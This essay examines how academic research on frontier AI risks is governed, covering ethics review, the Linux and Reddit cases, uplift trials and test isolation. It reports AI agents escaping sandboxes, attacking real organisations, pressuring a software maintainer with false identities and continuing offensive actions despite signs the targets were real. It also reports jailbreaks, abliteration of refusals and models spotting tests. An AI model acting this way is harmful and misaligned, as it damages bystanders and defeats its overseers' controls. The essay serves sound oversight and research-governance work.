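# Governing Academic Research on the Safety and Security Risks of Frontier AI Models

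## What this research involves and who has a say over it

Academic research on the risks of frontier AI is university research into what the most capable AI models might do wrong, or might help someone else do wrong. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can write prose, write software and operate other programs. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. The difference matters for governance because the developer of a closed model has some control over every experiment on it, while the developer of an open-weight model gives up most of its control when it releases the weights.

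Developers use *safeguards* such as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for signs of abuse. *Red teaming* means trying to make a system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. A *jailbreak* is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, mentions one that puts the harmful question in the past tense.

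Researchers look for three kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that a person will use the model to do harm, for instance by writing malicious software. Safety risk, in the narrow sense used here, is the risk that the model will itself cause harm, for instance by deceiving its user or damaging something it wasn't asked to touch. The term is also commonly used more broadly, and Bengio and colleagues include misuse in it. Security risk is the risk that someone will steal, tamper with or attack the model. These risks can overlap. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its refusals and use it to commit crimes.

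### Four kinds of study

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do. For example, a tester might give real software to an AI agent (a model that takes actions with little supervision) and count the security flaws it finds. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent found 77% of the flaws. Testers often want a version of the model without safeguards, because they can't measure an ability if the model refuses to use it.

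Other studies look at how a model tends to behave when left to itself. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for example, that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, has agreed to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's existing safeguards would detect this. Models have become better at distinguishing such tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

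Some of this research tests models' safeguards. In spring 2026 staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the safeguards responded with refusals, deletions or account suspensions, but the auditors got past them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. These results seem to conflict with the view of the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who argued in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a developer who uses every available layer of protection can make a closed model very secure, if not perfectly so, against consistent misuse. The four companies may not have been using every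 layer, or Casper's claim about consistent misuse may not cover a patient auditor who succeeds once.

A safeguard test cannot establish whether a model's answer would make any difference to a criminal. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. But the benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it, and one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail. The government auditors went further and showed their bomb plan to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that it would work, but this did not establish what the same person could have found in a library without the model.

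An *uplift study* measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers recruit people, give some of them the model and the rest only the ordinary internet, and compare how well each group does. For example, two groups of novices might attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that shares its difficult steps with a dangerous one. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Developers' decisions about safeguards can depend on it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

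### How a study can do harm

This research can harm the people who take part in it. A volunteer in an uplift study may leave knowing more about attacks, and a successful persuasion experiment changes what its participants believe. Researchers can be harmed too. Kevin Walsh, the official who oversaw the chatbot audit, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that people had lost sleep because of the work.

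This research can also hurt bystanders. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Live computer systems are also at risk. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The testers in both cases were about as well equipped as any in the world, so a university laboratory has no reason to expect its own tests to be safer.

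A true finding that could help someone do harm is an *information hazard*, and research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also do harm is *dual-use research*. The government auditors labelled the chatbots A to D in their table of results instead of naming them, and Walsh told Cybernews that his agency had debated hard whether to publish at all. He concluded that staying silent would mean ignoring the problem.

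Lastly, models and tools built for research can spread beyond it. A technique called "abliteration" finds the patterns in an open-weight model's weights that identify harmful requests, and cancels them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark before abliteration and about 3 after it. The tools are free and take only minutes on a small model. CBS News reported that by late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. If a research group removes a model's safeguards for an experiment and posts the result online, nobody can recall it afterwards. Nor can anyone recall a program that generates jailbreaks automatically once it has been posted.

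But without this research, only developers would know the risks. They already learn of most of them first. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data went into a model, what problems turned up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. Leading companies also run internal systems stronger than anything they sell. Company testers work extensively and see more than outsiders do. But commercial pressure can leave blind spots, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) observe in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, and nobody outside the company could tell if internal testing were poor.

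### One project and the bodies that can stop it

The intrusion study is an invented example. A lecturer in computer security, a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students, one of them a foreign national, want to know whether a closed frontier model helps with cyberattacks. Forty volunteers will try to break into a practice network, half with the model's help and half with a search engine. In a second experiment, the model will attack the same network by itself. Because the model runs on its developer's computers, the practice network needs at least one outside connection and cannot be fully sealed.

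The team goes first to the university's *ethics committee*, called an institutional review board in the United States, which reviews research on human participants. The committee will ask what the volunteers have agreed to, what will happen to their data and whether they will learn anything they could abuse. It may have no say over the second experiment, which has no participants, even though that experiment is more likely than the first to reach a computer belonging to someone outside the study.

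A funder can refuse to support research on a subject or attach conditions to a grant, such as a written plan for containing the model. Its influence is greatest before the grant begins. After that, its influence depends largely on what the team chooses to report.

The developer has the most direct power, because it can end the project by closing an account, and the team's requests will look like those of a criminal. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can accidentally hinder beneficial safety research when they act on suspicious use. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as lost access, which has prompted calls for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who follow stated rules in good faith. The developer also sets the *access level*, which is how far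 the team can see into the model. It may also update the model halfway through the experiment, so that the last ten of the twenty volunteers who have the model's help use a different version from the first ten.

A conference or journal can reject the finished paper, or ask the authors to leave out the details that would help an attacker. Its reviewers may ask whether the team followed *coordinated disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. But the experiment is over by then, so a rejection cannot undo an intrusion. It also does not stop the authors from posting the paper on their own website.

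The state also has a say. If the model gets out of the practice network, laws against unauthorised access to computers may apply to the team. Export rules may limit what the foreign student can see. The state can also help researchers get access. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit themselves to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", though the code does not make clear what these must be sufficient for.

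Any of these five bodies can stop the intrusion study, or part of it, and none can approve it on behalf of the others. The developer can still refuse a study that has ethics approval, and a prosecutor can still bring charges over one the developer has permitted. No single set of rules covers them all. Even for access alone, Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework that matches types of evaluation to the access they need and the security risks that follow. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, Hurel's summary of a discussion, reports that participants thought it too early for a definitive regulatory model. Their priority was a shared framework that could balance the needs of evaluation, security concerns and international cooperation. As a result of these gaps, a single body can block a useful study, while a dangerous experiment with no human participants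 can go ahead without review by any of them.

### What academics add

University researchers are one of several groups of outside testers, all in a weak position. On the evidence Bengio and colleagues gathered up to December 2025, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Nobody outside the industry can rebuild such a model to check a developer's claims. Outside red teams find problems that insiders miss, but they work with limited access, and finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. However, as open-weight models have become more capable, they have given researchers more to study without anyone's permission.

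The largest changes since then have affected *contracted evaluators*, organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed such evaluators in their companies. Under the first arrangement, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

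OpenAI followed in November with four organisations and drew sharper criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Both companies have given assessors much more access than any university gets. But they chose the evaluators and set the terms, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) makes the fair point that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a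 few firms.

Government institutes also depend on AI companies' goodwill. The UK's institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, more than any university could. But in September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get the two companies' new models to test.

Academics contribute mainly freedom to this group. They choose their own questions, including those no developer would pay to have answered, and they usually publish without asking anyone's permission. They also teach, so a project like the intrusion study trains two evaluators as well as producing a paper. But as Adan and colleagues define independence, an evaluator must be not only free to publish but also able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing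 exercises, and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funds and model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and rests on public documents, but the problem is hardly unique to Africa, because whoever supplies the access can withdraw it.

Limited budgets make academics more dependent on developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, running large models is so expensive that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work. Gifts from developers, such as the free ChatGPT subscriptions for up to 200,000 researchers described in OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, reduce the expense but increase the dependence. Academics also face greater personal risk. If a test triggers an alert at the developer, a company tester has an employer who can explain the work,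 whereas a doctoral student's thesis or a foreign student's visa may depend on keeping the account.

Academic work is also slow. The government auditors published within months of their tests, but OpenAI could already respond that they had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings*). Companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A peer-reviewed paper will usually come out even later, and by then its method may be more useful than its result if others can run it on the current model.

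## Ethics review in universities and by funders

The rules that ethics committees follow come largely from medicine and psychology. In the United States the main set is the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human subjects. It builds on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for biomedical and behavioural research. The Common Rule applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, and many universities choose to apply it more widely.

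### What a committee asks and what it can order

The committee first decides whether the project is research. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the Department of Health and Human Services' text of the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The definition excludes journalism about particular people, so a reporter and a lecturer who conduct the same interviews may face different rules. Both halves of the intrusion study are research under this definition.

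The project must also have a human subject, which the rule defines as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information, either by intervening or interacting with the person or by using private information that identifies them. The forty volunteers are human subjects because the team will measure how well each one performs. The model-only experiment yields information only about software, so the committee has no authority over it.

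Research on people can still be exempt from most of the rule. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The interventions must be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend. The team must also keep its records anonymous, show that a leak wouldn't damage the volunteers, or let the committee check its privacy arrangements. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles, and a team could argue in good faith that breaking into a practice network is a kind of puzzle. A careful committee might disagree, but the exemption depends on whether the session harms the volunteers, not on whether it makes them more dangerous to others.

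If a study isn't exempt, who reviews it depends on its level of risk. *Minimal risk* means the probable harm is no greater than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. If a minimal-risk study falls into certain listed categories, the committee's chair or an experienced member can approve it alone but cannot reject it. All other non-exempt studies go to a meeting of the committee, which must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no tie to the university. The committee may invite outside experts, who can't vote. For example, it could ask a network engineer whether volunteers might stray onto the public internet.

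To approve the study, the committee must find that the team has minimised the risks to subjects and that those risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It must also find that the team will choose subjects fairly, obtain their informed consent and protect their privacy. Informed consent requires the team to tell subjects what the study is for, what will happen, what could foreseeably go wrong and that they can leave without penalty.

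Within these limits, the committee can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it, and can send someone to observe it. It can also suspend a study that departs from the agreed terms or does unexpected serious harm to its subjects. University officials can block a study that the committee has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected.

### Why a jailbreak study may get no review

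Suppose that a doctoral student writes a program that generates jailbreaks and tries it on six models. She collects no information about any living person, so the work is not human-subjects research. She may be the only one who decides that, in which case her university's institutional review board (IRB) may never learn of the study. Virginia Commonwealth University requires researchers to submit exempt studies to its IRB, but its *IRB Mythbusters* explains that they may determine for themselves that a project has no human subjects. The Harvard Longwood Campus IRB also lets investigators make that determination.

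Sending the study to an ethics committee would not necessarily help either. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the section of the Common Rule on weighing risks and benefits, committees should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within their responsibility. The example given is an effect on public policy, which suggests a sensible purpose. Without such a limit, a committee could block a study of policing or abortion because its members feared the laws that might follow. But the same paragraph lets the committee count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour. When reviewing a jailbreak study, it may therefore consider how the findings could help developers fix their models, but not how they could help a criminal use them.

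The regulation does not define "long-range", so a committee could fairly decide that the exclusion doesn't cover a jailbreak that works on the day of publication, because its effects are immediate. The committee would still have little basis for weighing those effects, because the test in that paragraph is whether "risks to subjects" are reasonable. A stranger whose server the model attacks is not a subject, and neither is a research assistant who spends months reading a model's answers about mass murder, unless the team is also studying the assistant.

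The rule does address bystanders elsewhere, by requiring committees to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". If one of the forty volunteers reached a real company's network, the incident would have to be reported to the committee and the university. But this duty applies only after something has gone wrong, and only in a study that the rule already covers.

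### The Linux study at Minnesota

The limits of the definition became the subject of a public dispute in 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, by hiding them in small, apparently helpful changes they called "hypocrite commits". Between 9 and 21 August 2020 they sent the kernel's developers four such patches, one of which was valid, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). They used anonymous email accounts and did not ask anyone's permission.

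The ethics committee did not know about this at the time. The authors submitted the paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, where its four reviewers put it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. According to IEEE S&P (2021), one of the authors posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, after the conference had accepted the paper, and several people objected. The conference's chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's ethics committee, which ruled that the study was not human-subjects research. The conference kept the paper because of that ruling.

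In April 2021 an unrelated batch of poor patches from the same group reopened the matter. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then had to check the university's earlier changes, 435 according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The authors withdrew the paper before the conference could vote on retracting it. The conference examined the committee's file and found that the authors had supplied too little detail about the experiment, and that the paper's own description was ambiguous and in places misleading. The study also gave little support to its main claim, because developers had rejected all three faulty patches, though for various reasons and not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws.

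The authors are partly at fault, because they went to the committee late and told it too little. But the committee might have ruled the same way if it had been given a full description. The words "about whom" in the Common Rule leave room to argue that the team was gathering information about how patches get through review, not about the people who review them. After more than 170 recorded exchanges, the conference's members still disagreed over whether the developers were human subjects, though they agreed that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected.

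Kroah-Hartman, one of those people, was unhappy to hear about it only afterwards. Michael Oakes, the incoming head of research at Minnesota, accepted that the team should have asked permission, but he thought it misguided to send computer science experiments to ethics committees. In Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021), he argued that the oversight belonged in the department. A computer science department would understand a kernel patch better than an ethics committee would, but the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) records that the department's leaders learned the details of the study on 21 April, the day they suspended it. Moving the oversight there would change little unless researchers had to tell their department about such work beforehand.

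### The Reddit experiment at Zurich

Switzerland's federal Human Research Act requires approval from a cantonal ethics committee for research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. An online persuasion experiment falls outside that law, and the university's own committees review it instead.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested whether a language model could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that the team posted 1,783 AI-written comments. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In one, the model saw only the post. In another, it also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their posting history. In the third, the model had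 been trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted, but the people who replied did not know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in a study.

In this case, the university's spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025), the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in 2024. The application concerned the use of AI to reduce polarisation in political debate, and the Reddit experiment was one of its four studies. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the committee warned the team that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules. The university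 said the committee's decisions were not legally binding, and the team did not follow the advice.

The forum's moderators told their users about the experiment in late April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university at first stood by its approval, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported, though it had given the lead researcher a warning. A day later, Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) added that the researchers had ignored the committee's recommendations and that the university would review such studies more strictly. The researchers defended the experiment as a way to understand and resist manipulation by AI, but decided not to publish the results.

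An American committee would have had clearer authority over the study. The researchers interacted with the forum's users and measured whether they changed their opinions, so the users were plainly human subjects. The deception would have ruled out the exemption for harmless behavioural studies, which covers deceptive research only if people have agreed beforehand to be misled. The university would have been bound by a rejection. But the Common Rule also lets a committee waive consent in some circumstances, such as when a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise, and another committee might have accepted that argument.

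### Proposed repairs

The oldest proposal for computing is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the Belmont Report's three principles of respect for persons, beneficence (weighing probable harm against probable good and reducing the harm) and justice. It also adds respect for law and the public interest, as one reader explained in a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Its most useful change is to extend concern beyond research subjects to other people the research may affect. This made the argument over who counted as a subject in the Linux study much less important. The conference concluded that the study had breached the report's guidelines on consent and on balancing harm against benefit, since an experiment on a simulated software project could have taught as much at less risk.

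The same question would improve many jailbreak studies. A team can often show that a model's safeguards fail by asking for something forbidden but harmless instead of working instructions for a weapon. However, the Menlo Report has no committee of its own, and nobody has to apply it before a study begins. IEEE S&P called it the standard for ethical computer science research in the United States, but the conference's reviewers applied it to the Linux study only after the public row. The conference then set up an ethics committee, and *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as part of a wider movement at security conferences.

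A large AI funding programme at Stanford University releases no money to a project until the team has completed the university's Ethics and Society Review. Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the scheme, reported in 2021 on its first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people consulted, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

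These answers are encouraging, especially because academics seldom ask for more paperwork. But they come from one university and from people who may have hoped for further grants, and they don't show whether the process prevented harm. The scheme also reaches only people who need the programme's money. It would cover the intrusion study's model-only experiment if the programme paid for it, but a student with an ordinary chatbot subscription could write her jailbreak program without applying to anyone.

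Biology has more experience with institutional review for misuse. Under a US policy issued in May 2024, federally funded scientists were to check their planned work against lists of dangerous agents and worrying results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If the work matched, a review body at their institution would assess it and help draw up a risk-reduction plan, which the funding agency would have to approve. For computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, the policy encouraged oversight but didn't require it.

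The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The deadline passed in September without a replacement, so universities had to plan around a policy that the government had already decided to change. Proposals to copy the biological model for AI should account for how much it depends on federal funding and on the government of the day.

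Private funders can act without waiting for a government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, prepared for members of the International Bio Funders' Compact, sets out a three-step review for proposals already shortlisted on scientific merit. The review begins with a rapid screen for work involving pathogens known to cause epidemics, changes that could make an agent more harmful, or agents of unknown risk. Proposals that involve none of these go forward under ordinary checks.

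If the screen flags a proposal, the funder assesses it in detail. The applicants must show that they can work safely, that they have reduced the remaining risk, that substantial public health benefits are likely soon and that no safer research could achieve the same ends. The funder also looks at the laboratory's safety record and the expertise of its safety staff. Finally, the funder settles the precautions, including plans for handling sensitive findings before publication and for stopping work and notifying the funder if the research unexpectedly produces a dangerous result.

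Much of this would suit hazardous AI research, but the guidance for work done entirely on computers is incomplete. The first screening question is whether a project is of this kind. If it is, the detailed guidance is unfinished, and funders must rely on their own rules or someone else's for now. NTI also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical organisms or sequences, and promises a separate framework for it. A study of whether a chatbot will help plan the release of a pathogen would therefore leave the process at the first question if it involved no laboratory work.

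Few universities appear to have policies written specifically for hazardous AI research in 2025 and 2026, and a team that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model will usually find that no committee's remit mentions such work. Federal agencies could act without new legislation, because the Common Rule allows them to apply some or all of its requirements to research they fund that it does not otherwise cover. But if they applied the requirements unchanged to experiments on models alone, committees would be assessing risks to human subjects in studies that have no human subjects.

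### Whether more review would help

Researchers have good reasons to resist another ethics committee. Review takes time, and a study of a frontier model loses value when the developer replaces the model. People who want to misuse a model don't need approval, so slow review mainly delays researchers who would report what they find.

Review can also become a formality that replaces thought. At Minnesota, a ruling that the study was outside the ethics committee's remit helped keep the paper in the conference programme, although the ruling did not mean that the study was ethical. Committee members may also not understand the work. IEEE S&P observed that many ethical problems in security research, such as how to disclose a software flaw, may be completely unfamiliar to them. If they can't tell a routine test from a dangerous one, they may delay both or approve both.

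Supporters of review can answer that not every project needs the same review. The rapid screen in the funders' guidance spares low-risk proposals a long assessment, and the Common Rule already allows a single reviewer to assess some studies while others go to the full board. The Common Rule sorts studies by risk to participants, but AI research would have to be sorted by risk to anyone the experiment could affect, including people outside the study.

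One question on a short form might be whether the study will act on people or computer systems outside the team without permission. For the Linux and Reddit studies, the answer would have been yes. The intrusion study would need a closer look because its practice network has an outside connection. Another question might be whether the study will produce something that would help an attacker if it got out, such as a jailbreak generator or a model without safeguards. A student who sends well-known jailbreaks to a chatbot and asks for harmless answers could say no to both and start the same day. A project like the trial of novices in a biology laboratory would go to a panel with at least one biologist and one person who understood the model.

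This answers the complaint about delay better than the complaint about expertise. AI researchers have no agreed list of dangerous experiments comparable to the lists of known pathogens that biologists can use to screen proposals, and a test that is harmless on one model may be harmful on its successor. Universities would need to share specialist reviewers, since few could staff a review panel alone. The form would also depend on honest answers from researchers who want to avoid delays, so someone would have to check a sample of the studies they declared harmless.

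At Zurich, the ethics committee saw the problem and the researchers went ahead anyway, so better questions would not have been enough. Whoever reviews the riskiest projects must be able to delay them until the team has dealt with the objections. An American ethics committee can do this for research on people, and a funder can do it for any project that can't start without its money.

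## Running a hazardous study safely

Once reviewers have approved a hazardous study, the team has to answer its question while creating as little danger as possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much planning this can take. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and it had to do so without anyone making a dangerous virus.

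### Stating the threat

The team should first write down its *threat model*, a description of who might do harm and how AI might help them. The *Issue Brief* on evaluation practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends basing tests on detailed threat models or deep knowledge of the field, and consulting subject experts from the design of a test to its interpretation. It also suggests that evaluators consider measuring *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already find with a search engine.

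The biology trial was designed mostly around the threat of a novice learning laboratory skills without anyone's help. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. As in other uplift studies, the comparison group had only the ordinary internet, so the trial measured marginal risk.

The threat model also determines whether the team needs a model without safeguards. The AI systems in the biology trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so the trial is better evidence of what a beginner could learn from the systems than of what a member of the public would get from the ordinary product. If the intrusion study is about a novice with a chatbot subscription, the team should leave the safeguards on, because a real novice would face them. If it is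 about what will happen once anyone can download an equally capable model, the team has to remove them, which makes the rest of the study more dangerous and more expensive.

### Replacing the dangerous task

A *proxy task* is a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. In the five that Hong and colleagues used, participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The virus was an engineered adeno-associated virus, a type that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and it carried the gene for a fluorescent protein instead of anything harmful.

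The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

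The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19% respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result does not show that AI made no difference.

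The researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The AI group got further through the individual steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

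The proxies made the trial safe but somewhat reduced its validity. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, separated the work into distinct tasks and simplified the DNA assembly, so someone who completed all five tasks might still be unable to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. But the participants were not allowed to study at home and had only eight weeks, restrictions that a determined criminal would not face. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real risk. Hong and colleagues warn that it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because newer models and tools may help novices more.

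Cybersecurity researchers have their own proxy, the *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the attacker must find secret text hidden on a practice machine. The exercise is harmless only if the target is fictional. In a 2026 exercise, the made-up company had the same name as a real website, and an AI agent attacked the real one. The intrusion team can avoid this by using web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them.

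### Isolating the test environment

The biology trial used a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of protection. The researchers required participants to complete safety training online and in person before they started, and excluded anyone who could not. This made the trial safer but slightly less realistic, because a criminal working alone might have no such training.

Tests of AI agents need stricter isolation than tests of chatbots because an agent can act on its own within seconds and continue for hours, while a chatbot's dangerous answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Cybersecurity exercises also reward agents for persisting and for finding ways around obstacles. Evaluators may run these exercises thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually occur.

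Several failures of isolation came to light in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw before attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

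These models did not have to break out of their test environments, because a configuration error had left an internet connection open. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built the environments, and the models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the error. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped expose the problem sooner. Irregular later traced its customers' incidents, including one at OpenAI, to a single fault, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several laboratories, and a university that borrows a test environment should check it as carefully as one it has built.

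Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real targets were part of a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that judgement. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model, Mythos 5, continued to take offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, but it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Isolation matters even more for a university, because its researchers can't retrain a closed model to behave better.

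The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents an open connection so that they would have the tools a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

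AISI identified several mistakes in its set-up. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

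Both organisations paused their riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI promised to require a justification for internet access, monitor tests live and reconsider their design, including whether each task was solvable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that by 1 October it had made these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its evaluations.

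Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions the company imposed on outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, an agent must run in a hardened *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers must verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the challenge has a solution. Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if the connection is open by mistake. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false.

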